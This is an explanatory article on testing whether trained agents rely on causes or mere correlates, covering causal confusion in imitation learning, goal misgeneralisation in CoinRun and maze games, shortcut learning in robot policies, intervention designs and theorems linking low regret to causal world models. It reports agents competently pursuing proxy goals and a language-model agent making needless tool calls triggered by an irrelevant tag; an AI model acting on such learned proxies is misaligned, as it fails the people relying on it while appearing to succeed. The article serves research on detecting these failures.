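# Testing whether an agent's internal world model encodes causes or mere correlates

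## Causes, correlates and what a network's activations can show

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program that drives a car or one that answers questions with the help of a search engine. Most agents today are neural networks, trained either by *reward* (a score for doing well at a task) or by imitating an expert. Either way, many features of the surroundings accompany success during training, but only some of them affect it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have methods for finding which features a network represents and which it acts on. These findings matter most when the surroundings change, because a feature that merely accompanied success in training may no longer do so.

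*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the usual illustration. Two networks of identical design learn to drive by copying a human. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both closely match the human's recorded actions, but only B drives well on the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and A drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so a pedestrian in the road does not switch it on, and A has no trigger to start braking.

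That story is a thought experiment, but experiments show the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous move as a small digit on the screen of the video game Pong. Networks given the digit predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than networks without it, but scored worse when they played. The paper also reprints driving results from a simulator built on Grand Theft Auto V. A network with access to the car's past positions had lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

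*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) notes that the digit was added artificially, and reports the same failure without any such addition. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats its last action is right at every moment of the recording except when the light turns green, so on the road the car never sets off. Some of the simulated running robots in the paper's experiments also never started to move.

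Later work has not solved the problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a persistent hazard of imitation learning and cite robot policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. They also note an opposing view that attributes the problem to covariate shift, in which a copied policy's own errors lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated. Both explanations could be true of the same agent, and a tester can change a single feature and observe the action without choosing between them.

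Training by reward can also teach an agent to rely on a mere correlate. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and on mathematics problems, which do not. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like a web-index label. When the researchers put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent called the search tool on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% compared with 84.4%), so anyone who graded only the answers would probably have missed the extra searches.

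### A coin and a flag

A smaller example lets us define the terms exactly. An arena contains a coin and a flag, each on the left or the right. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), the coin is placed on either side with equal probability. The flag then goes on the same side as the coin with probability 0.95 and on the opposite side otherwise. The agent sees both, walks left or right, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the coin's side and 0 otherwise. The set-up is similar to, but simpler than, CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training.

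A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy "go to the coin" earns a reward of 1 per episode, while "go to the flag" averages 0.95 because the coin and flag are in different places in one episode out of twenty. Those episodes are *distinguishing cases*, situations in which the two policies produce different actions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses *causal models* that consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from those that directly influence it. Arrows show the direct influences. The arena has four variables: coin C, flag F, action A and reward R. Arrows run from C to F, from C to R and from A to R, but not from F to R. The policy determines whether C, F or both have arrows into A.

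An *intervention* forces a variable to take a value. The notation is do(F = left), and its effect is to delete the arrows into F and leave the other rules alone. Seeing the flag on the left and putting it there are different things:

P(C = left | F = left) = 0.95, but P(C = left | do(F = left)) = 0.5.

When someone places the flag by hand, it gives no information about the coin, so a flag-following agent's average reward drops from 0.95 to 0.5. Placing the flag by hand is one kind of *distribution shift*, a change between training and testing in how situations arise.

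A *cause* of the objective is a feature that affects whether the agent succeeds when everything else is held fixed. A *correlate* accompanies success in training, but changing it alone doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds. The agent's action must be among the things held fixed. If an agent follows the flag, moving the flag changes where the agent walks and therefore its reward. The flag is still a correlate, because when the action is fixed, say at walking left, only the coin's position determines the outcome. De Haan and colleagues use "cause" slightly differently, to mean anything that influences the expert's action, but the pedestrian is a cause in both senses.

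A neural network computes in steps called *layers*. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones, called its *activations*. Suppose left is −1 and right is +1, and the arena agent has one hidden layer with two activations, h₁ = C and h₂ = F. Its action is the sign of w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where training fixes the weights w₁ and w₂. Weights of (1, 0) give a coin-follower, and weights of (0, 1) give a flag-follower.

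### Why training can settle on the flag

The coin earns more, but whether the network learns to use it depends on how easily it can extract each feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drew images with a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the right label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied on its colour even if that was the less reliable predictor. A big flag beside a small coin could lead an agent to rely on the flag in the same way.

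Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for this in an idealised model of early training. Let α be the share of examples in which correlate and cause agree, and let each feature have a "strength", a number for how readily the network picks it up. The network learns the correlate first if

(strength of correlate) × (2α − 1) > (strength of cause).

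With α = 0.95 the factor is 0.9, so a flag about 11% stronger than the coin is enough.

More data can reverse the preference. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat a learner as a compressor that minimises the combined length of its rule and the corrections for the rule's errors on the training examples. A rule that predicts the coin's side from the flag needs about 0.29 bits of corrections per example, the entropy of a 95-to-5 guess. If the coin rule takes 1,000 bits more to write down, it gives the shorter total after roughly 3,500 examples. They found that the features networks relied on followed this pattern on a set of coloured digits. They also predict that with still more data, learners will switch again, to complicated cues that are specific to the training environments.

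In some set-ups, data does not help. Guo and colleagues study a small network that corrects a robot's main policy by learning to predict the difference between the human operator's action and the policy's action. If the network also receives the policy's action as an input, it can copy that part of the difference exactly, and they prove that the task then reduces to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, make the more general point that when hidden factors influence the recordings, demonstrations alone cannot in general identify the expert's policy without further assumptions.

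All of this concerns networks that learn from labelled examples or demonstrations, and extending it to networks that learn from reward is partly an analogy. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that, with reward, learning a false link may depend on how well the agent learns the task. Their agents formed the false link between tag and tool only for web search, which they had learned to use well. Tags that suggested programming, attached to the mathematics problems, had little effect, and the agents had made little progress on those problems.

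### Encoding, acting, and knowing what changes what

People who ask whether an agent "has learned the cause" may be asking any of three things.

1. Do the activations encode the cause? That is, could someone who saw only the activations work out where the coin is?
2. Does the policy act on it? If the encoded coin moved and nothing else did, would the action change?
3. Does the agent represent what changes what, for instance that moving the coin would change the reward for walking left, while moving the flag would not?

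Small variations on the arena agent show that the answers to these questions can differ. In two of the variants below, the network also uses the coin's position to forecast each action's reward, which is about the simplest computation that could justify answering "yes" to the third question.

| Hidden activations | Action follows | Encodes the coin? | Acts on the coin? | Represents what changes what? | Reward in training | Reward with flag placed at random |
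|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | Flag | No | No | No | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Coin and flag | Flag | Yes | No | No | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Coin and flag | Coin | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Coin, flag, forecasts | Flag | Yes | No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Coin, flag, forecasts | Better forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The three flag-followers behave identically in every possible arrangement of coin and flag, so watching them walk cannot tell them apart. The same is true of the two coin-followers. An agent cannot act on the coin unless something inside it carries the coin's position, but otherwise a "yes" to one question is little evidence about the next. Even the "no" in the first row needs care, because someone who read the flag's side off that network would guess the coin's side correctly in 95% of training episodes.

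Philosophers of cognitive science distinguished encoding information from using it before anyone applied the distinction to agents like these. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several fields use the word "representation", similarly argues that information one brain area never passes on to the rest of the system has no role in producing behaviour.

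The condition about error helps a tester choose a label for the flag-follower's activation h₂. "The flag's position" describes h₂ better than "the coin's position", because h₂ always matches the flag's position but fails to match the coin's in every distinguishing case. Without this condition, a tester might choose the coin label, because h₂ agrees with the coin in 95% of training episodes and drives every action.

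### Two meanings of "causal" and two of "world model"

The flag-follower also shows why the word "causal" is confusing in this subject. Changing its activation h₂ changes the action, so h₂ is causal in one sense. But h₂ represents the flag, and changing the flag does not change which action earns the reward. An activation can therefore control everything an agent does and still represent only a correlate.

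Published definitions of a causal world model use both senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, call a world model causal if it determines some varying aspect of the network's output. They add this condition because a network may hold a good model in one group of activations while its output depends only on another group, as in the second row of the table. By their test, the flag-follower has a causal world model whose content is the flag. It would fail their separate test for a *learned* world model, because the arena is so simple that the input already shows the flag's side. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the same phrase for a model of what influences what in the environment, which the flag-follower lacks.

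"World model" is also ambiguous. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) distinguish models that understand the present situation from models that predict what comes next, and they regard understanding as primary. Li and colleagues consider only the present state and leave the effects of actions to future work. In the arena, a model of the present state is whatever holds the positions of the coin and the flag, and questions about encoding and acting concern this model. Knowing what changes what requires a predictor, but a predictor can also rely on correlates. One that had learned "walking to the flag brings a reward" would be right 95% of the time in training but no better than chance once somebody placed the flag at random.

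The main methods for looking inside a network read or change the activations at a *site*, which is a set of activations at a given layer and position. *Probing* trains a small model to predict a feature of the environment from the activations at a site. *Activation patching* replaces those activations with ones recorded in another run and measures the effect on the output. *Causal abstraction* compares a whole network with a simple causal model by checking whether interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the model.

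*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes what probing and patching can establish. A successful probe shows that the feature can be decoded from that layer, but not that the network uses it. A successful patch shows that changing the site changes the output under the conditions tested. The site may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may differ on new inputs. Neither result is evidence about whether the feature causes reward. To establish that, the tester has to move the coin and the flag, or already know the rule that assigns the reward.

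## Stating the rival hypotheses and building cases that separate them

Moving the coin or the flag is informative only if the rival explanations of the agent's behaviour predict different results. The tester therefore begins by writing each explanation as a causal model and listing the situations where the predictions differ. In the arena, the two models share the arrows that describe the environment and differ only in the arrow into the action:

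- Cause hypothesis: A = C, with an arrow from the coin to the action.
- Correlate hypothesis: A = F, with an arrow from the flag to the action.

The predictions differ only in two cases, "coin left, flag right" and "coin right, flag left", each of which occurs in 2.5% of ordinary episodes.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, studied a maze much like the arena. The agent walks to a fork, and a reward pill lies at the end of one of the two corridors. Agent A trained only in mazes where a sand floor went with a pill on the left and a grass floor with a pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations. Both agents collected the pill when the researchers merely watched them in the familiar mazes. To tell the agents apart, the researchers switched the pill's location at random, did the same separately with the floor, and recorded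 which corridor the agent took. They calculated the effect of the pill as

P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(goes left | floor, pill left) × P(floor),

where the sum runs over the two floors. Suppose an agent follows the floor and ignores the pill. In the familiar mazes it goes left every time the pill is on the left. The formula gives only 0.5, because it weights each floor by how common it is overall.

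This procedure would fail in the arena because the flag's position depends on the coin's. If the tester fixes the coin and lets the usual rule place the flag, the flag ends up beside the coin 95% of the time, and an agent that follows the flag performs as well as it did in training. The tester has to fix both positions, as in do(C = left, F = right), or move the coin after the flag is placed.

Putting the two objects in different places usually makes a distinguishing case, but not always. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition for agents trained by reward. It compares the true goal with a *proxy goal*, such as "go to the corner where the cheese usually is". A level (one layout of the environment) is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true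 reward by more than a chosen amount. If the only route to the corner runs past the cheese, a mouse heading for the corner collects the cheese anyway, so the level is not distinguishing.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on this subject had the problem of a correlate that leads the agent past the cause. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

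An agent that runs right will touch many coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could account for the 3.63-point difference. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

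In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained their own CoinRun agent and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same as with a visible coin, which is good evidence that seeing the coin did not affect where the agent went. Langosco and colleagues' results are slightly less clear-cut. Their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so a weak attraction to coins may have survived in some agents.

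An agent that ignores the coin might be moving right or heading for the wall that always stood beside the coin. These two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, as the "move right" hypothesis predicts.

The same agent had a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and adding a coin did not discernibly change them. The agent had therefore picked up two different correlates, one in its policy and one in its reward estimates. A tester who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall.

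### How many distinguishing cases training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues instead trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, in three maze games:

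- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels before the agent reliably sought the cheese.
- In Keys and Chests, only opening chests earns a reward, but keys are scarce in training and plentiful in the test. The threshold was again about 10%.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish. About 1% was enough.

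They also prove that rare distinguishing levels may fail to correct an agent. Training only finds a policy within some margin of the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can fall within the margin. In the arena, training that stops within 0.05 of the best average reward can leave the agent pursuing the flag. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not predict when it will.

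### Four versions of every scene

Distinguishing cases are just as rare in testing if the tester waits for them to arise. In 200 ordinary arena episodes, about 10 are distinguishing, and an agent that follows the flag still collects about 190 of the 200 rewards. If an agent goes to the coin in 8 of those 10 cases, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to rule out guessing. Collecting 40 distinguishing cases this way would take about 800 episodes.

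Constructing these cases is quicker. The tester takes an ordinary scene with the coin and flag both on the left and makes four versions, keeping everything else (lighting, starting position, random seed) the same. The tester leaves both objects in place in one version, moves only the flag in another, moves only the coin in a third, and moves both in the fourth. Suppose the tester does this with 20 scenes and gets the results in the last column.

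| Version | Coin | Flag | Coin-follower goes | Flag-follower goes | Agent went right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | Left | Left | Left | Left | 0 of 20 |
| Flag only | Left | Right | Left | Right | 2 of 20 |
| Coin only | Right | Left | Right | Left | 16 of 20 |
| Both changed | Right | Right | Right | Right | 20 of 20 |

The agent went to the coin in 18 of the 20 flag-only cases and 16 of the 20 coin-only cases, or 34 of 40 overall (85%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 71% to 93%). The interval excludes both 0%, which a flag-follower would score, and 50%, which a guesser would score. It is calculated as if the 40 episodes were independent, but each scene supplies two of them, so a careful tester would check whether the six failures come from a few odd scenes.

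The versions in which coin and flag agree are also necessary. An agent that always goes left would score 50% on the distinguishing cases, the same as a guesser, and the "both changed" version exposes it because it still goes left. The "neither changed" version shows how much the action varies when nothing relevant has moved. With all four, the tester can calculate how far each object moves the action. Write p for the share of episodes in which the agent went right:

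effect of coin = ½ [(p(coin only) − p(neither)) + (p(both) − p(flag only))]
= ½ [(0.8 − 0) + (1.0 − 0.1)] = 0.85.

The same calculation for the flag gives ½ [(0.1 − 0) + (1.0 − 0.8)] = 0.15. So this agent relies mostly on the coin, but the flag also has some influence. Neither original hypothesis allows for that, so the tester would need a third model in which both objects have arrows into the action.

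### Incompetence or the wrong target

The arena offers only two directions, so an agent that fails to reach the coin in a distinguishing case always ends up at the flag, even if it is confused rather than following the flag. Adding a third, empty exit would help separate these explanations, because a confused agent would sometimes take it while a flag-follower would still go to the flag.

The 2026 version of a robot test applies the same idea by scoring the wrong task as well as the correct one. It uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects according to written instructions. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to evaluate a new training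 method called DILL. The instruction is the cause and the camera view is the correlate. In training, the robot sees five "left" tasks only from cameras on the left (10° to 25°) and five "right" tasks only from cameras on the right (55° to 70°). The test swaps the pairing by giving the robot a "right" task with the camera at 10°, or a "left" task with the camera at 70°.

Besides success, the researchers report a *shortcut degree*, which is how often the robot does a task that was paired with the current camera view in training instead of the task it was instructed to do. They also test each group of tasks from a new camera position midway between the two ranges, without swapping anything.

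| Training method | Success, familiar pairing | Success, new midway view | Success, swapped pairing | Shortcut degree, swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary imitation with more varied images | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

The zero in the first row does not seem to come from an inability to work from unexpected angles. The robot had already seen the scene from 10° and 70° in training, and in 73% of the swapped tests it competently did the wrong task. The remaining 27% fit neither hypothesis and may be plain failures. The robot is less competent from the midway view, where success falls to 22% even though the tasks are not swapped.

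More varied images raised success on the familiar pairings but barely reduced use of the shortcut. DILL, which trains the robot to predict a summary of the coming frames that leaves out viewpoint, background and lighting, nearly eliminated it. When Kim and colleagues swapped pairings of camera view and target colour on a physical robot, ordinary imitation followed the command 29.7% of the time and took the shortcut 47.2% of the time. DILL followed the command 80.2% of the time and never took the shortcut.

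Success and shortcut degree can also change at different times. As Xing and colleagues made the training data more varied, their robots first stopped doing the wrong task and only later learned to do the right one. A tester who recorded only success would have seen no change at first. A weakness of shortcut degree is that, in these experiments, it depended on people judging which task the robot was attempting.

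Their experiments also show that variety helps only if it breaks the link between cause and correlate. A physical robot had learned two objects, each from its own camera view. When they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both views, success on the swapped pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and the shortcut degree fell from 0.6 to 0. In simulation, they increased the number of camera views from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own view. The robot's success on new pairings dropped to zero because the view now identified the task exactly.

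Agents in games can also be scored on how well they pursue the correlate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated how much reward their agents would have received if the proxy had been the goal, and the agents that failed on distinguishing levels scored highly by that measure. Some of the test levels had no solution, so they trained other agents only on distinguishing levels and used those agents' scores as an estimate of the most a competent agent could achieve.

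Performance far worse than random can be evidence that an agent has learned the wrong target, because being wrong so consistently takes some skill. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide, collected one penalty after another and did far worse than it would have by moving randomly. They call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, and their definition also requires that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting after a little further tuning.

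A more formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable the path is if the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how probable it is if the agent follows an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, the goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that began with aimless wandering. But the paths were scripted, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. It also requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, so in practice testers usually name a few likely targets and score each one.

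### When the correlate is unknown or is one of many

Naming likely targets is hard when nobody knows which features the agent relies on. An evaluator can start by listing everything that stayed constant in training or always varied together. Shah and colleagues point out that this list is long for any real system, including such things as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and that designers miss relevant kinds of variety even in simple image classification. They suggest measuring what fraction of these fixed features cause failures when varied.

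If the list has ten features with two values each, there are 1,024 possible arrangements, but the tester doesn't need to try them all. By setting each feature at random, independently of the others, the tester can estimate each one's average effect from a few hundred episodes. Estimating the effects of features that matter only in combination takes many more episodes.

Sometimes the training reward does not determine which feature is the cause. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). "Reach yellow things" and "reach lines" had both earned full reward in training, so only the designer can say whether the agent was wrong. The tester needs the designer's answer before labelling either feature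 the cause.

A computer can also search for distinguishing cases when the correlate is unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that look for levels with high *regret*, where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. If the agent is following a proxy, the levels with the highest regret tend to be the distinguishing ones. The strongest version could edit levels and was given the exact best achievable reward. It worked at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. When the method had to estimate the best achievable reward from past play, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests, because agents rarely achieved a good result in the distinguishing levels. The approach also requires a reward signal that is correct in unusual situations, which are often the ones designers have thought about least.

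An algorithm can also generate the hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues gave theirs images, without reward information, from 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved. The algorithm compared these with the training images and produced two candidate goals, one matching "get the coin" and the other "reach the right-hand end". A person could then look at one typical image for each and pick the intended goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it generates its candidates, and one success on CoinRun is weak evidence that it would find the right pair elsewhere.

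Shortcuts are hard to identify in large robot datasets because the parts of such a dataset differ in background, camera, lighting and robot all at once. Xing and colleagues told three robot policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of their training data. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, but the researchers say they could not tell which features the policies relied on. A test that varied only the camera would not rule out reliance on the other features. Kim and colleagues add that DILL addresses only visual correlates and could miss others, such as the wording of instructions or demonstrators' habits.

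### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and argue that evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. They apply the scheme to activations, but it works equally well for behaviour:

- Observation: "In 200 ordinary episodes, the agent nearly always went to the coin's side." This supports a claim about what goes together in ordinary episodes. It does not support "the agent follows the coin", since a flag-follower's record would look much the same.
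- Intervention: "When we moved the coin and left the flag alone, the agent usually changed direction." This supports a claim about the average effect of moving the coin, in scenes like those tested.
- Counterfactual: "In this particular episode, the agent would have gone right if the coin had been on the right." This is a claim about a single case, and an average of 85% does not establish it.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean something stronger than the method supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. Their checks also showed that annotators hardly agreed on how confident to be in their own labels, which gives some reason for caution.

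Claims at the counterfactual level are easier to test in a simulator than elsewhere. Déletang and colleagues describe a simulator that records the random seed, so a tester can rewind an episode, change one thing and run it again with everything else the same. The tester can then directly check a claim about the agent such as "it would have gone right". Nobody can rewind a physical robot to the same moment with the same sensor noise, so its tester can only repeat similar scenes and report an average.

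## What behaviour under changed conditions can prove

A test on a few dozen scenes supports claims about scenes of that kind. Several theorems prove that in the limiting case, where an agent does well under every change of a certain type, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. In this section, "world model" means a model that predicts what will happen, not a record of the present state.

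Researchers call results of this kind *selection theorems*. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* defines them as proofs that agents selected by some criterion have some property. The post's intuition for this one is that, to keep its reward high while people disturb the world around it, an agent must take account of whatever influences the reward, whatever influences those things, and so on.

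The idea that a good controller of a system must contain a model of it goes back at least to the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller bases its action on the system's state by a fixed rule, which could be "do the same thing in every state".

### Low regret under every local change

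Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. If the agent's regret (the shortfall from the best possible average reward) is low under a large enough set of changes, an outsider can use its choices to work out an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the reward. The model is exact if regret is zero. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate model can calculate a low-regret policy for each change.

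The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are putting the coin on the left and moving it to the opposite side. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these changes and with the loss of some of its inputs. The tester tells the agent which change is in force. The theorem also covers agents that cope with unannounced changes, because they could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement.

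The proof also relies on four assumptions:

- The tester knows the reward function, meaning how much each action earns in each situation.
- The action does not alter anything in the environment that goes on to affect the reward. A program that labels images satisfies this, but a robot that moves objects usually does not.
- No single policy is best under every possible arrangement of the environment.
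- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

The original arena violates the third assumption. An agent that always goes to the coin earns the full reward wherever the coin and the flag are, so it can behave perfectly without any model of how the two are related. The theorem becomes relevant only when the coin is out of sight and the agent has to judge where it probably is.

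The fourth assumption is that the environment is not one of the exceptions allowed by "almost all" in the theorem's statement. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes how widely the reward varies but not its average. Altering that variable never changes the best action, so the agent's choices can't reveal its influence. If someone drew an environment's probabilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. This is less reassuring for games and simulators, because their designers often choose exact ties and certainties.

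### Finding the point where the choice flips

The proof extracts probabilities by mixing two interventions and finding the mixture at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose going left is better than going right by 0.6 on average under one intervention, and worse by 0.3 under another. If the tester applies the first with probability q and the second otherwise, the average advantage of going left is

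0.6q − 0.3(1 − q) = 0.9q − 0.3,

which is zero at q = 1/3. An agent with no regret goes right below one third and left above it.

A variation on the example shows how this reveals a causal model. The coin is now behind a screen, and finding it on the left earns 0.9, while finding it on the right earns 0.3. There is also a switch on the wall. When the switch is down, the coin is equally likely to be on either side, as before, but when it is up, the coin is on the left with probability 0.75. The tester knows the rewards but not these probabilities, and wants to find out whether the switch or the flag influences the coin.

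The tester fixes the switch and the flag by hand and announces that the coin will be put on the right with probability 1 − q, and that otherwise the tester won't interfere with it. The flag is in the same place either way, so it doesn't reveal which case applies. If P is the unknown probability that the coin is on the left when the tester doesn't interfere, going left has an average advantage of 0.9P − 0.3(1 − P) in that case. When the tester puts the coin on the right, the advantage is −0.3. The average over both cases is zero when P = 0.25/q, where q is now the flip point.

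| Switch | Flag | Choice flips at q = | Inferred chance that coin is on left | Advantage of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Left | 1/3 | 0.75 | +0.6 |
| Up | Right | 1/3 | 0.75 | +0.6 |
| Down | Left | 1/2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Down | Right | 1/2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |

Moving the switch changes the inferred probability and moving the flag does not, so there is an arrow to the coin from the switch but not from the flag. The tester learned this only by watching which way the agent walks.

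In larger environments, the procedure starts with the variables that affect the reward directly and works upstream, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones. Richens and Everitt estimate each flip point by drawing q at random many times and counting the agent's choices. With 1,000 draws per row, the standard error on the 0.75 in the table would be about 0.03.

### How regret blurs the model

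An agent with some regret may change its choice a little too early or too late. If its regret is never more than 0.03 in this example, a change at 1/3 means that the coin's probability of being on the left is between 0.675 and 0.825, and a change at 1/2 means that it is between 0.45 and 0.55. These ranges don't overlap, so the switch must influence the coin. If the regret could be as high as 0.1, the ranges become 0.5 to 1 and 0.33 to 0.67. These overlap, so the tester can no longer be sure that the switch influences the coin.

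Richens and Everitt prove the general version of this. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. If the tester draws an arrow only when the ranges do not overlap, the recovered graph may omit weak influences but contains no false ones.

They also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one influencing the other. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in average reward between the two actions, the method identified the direction of influence correctly in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The "agent" was a program that calculated the best action and chose between the two at random whenever the worse one was within the regret bound, so the result shows that the method tolerates imprecise choices, but not that trained networks satisfy the assumptions.

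The theorem also limits what training can achieve. In recordings of an undisturbed arena, the coin and flag appear together 95% of the time, which fits "the coin determines the flag" and "the flag determines the coin" equally well. Without further assumptions or some interventions in its data, the learner cannot identify the right graph, so no training method can guarantee low regret under all the changes.

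### Agents that pursue many goals

A later theorem varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and receives instructions such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the *failure rate*.

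They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate its environment's *transition probabilities*, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. The error for a transition with probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The bound is similar (0.071) for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 that can handle goals of depth 1,001, so even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event is possible.

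This proof also relies on a flip in the agent's choice. Suppose a door opens with unknown probability P when the agent pushes it. The tester offers the agent a choice of two goals: the door opens at most r times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than r times. As r rises from 0 to 100, the best agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of openings, which is about 30 if P = 0.3 and about 50 if P = 0.5.

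Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. But the recovered probabilities had a low average error, which shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for agents that do well on average, although the environment was tiny.

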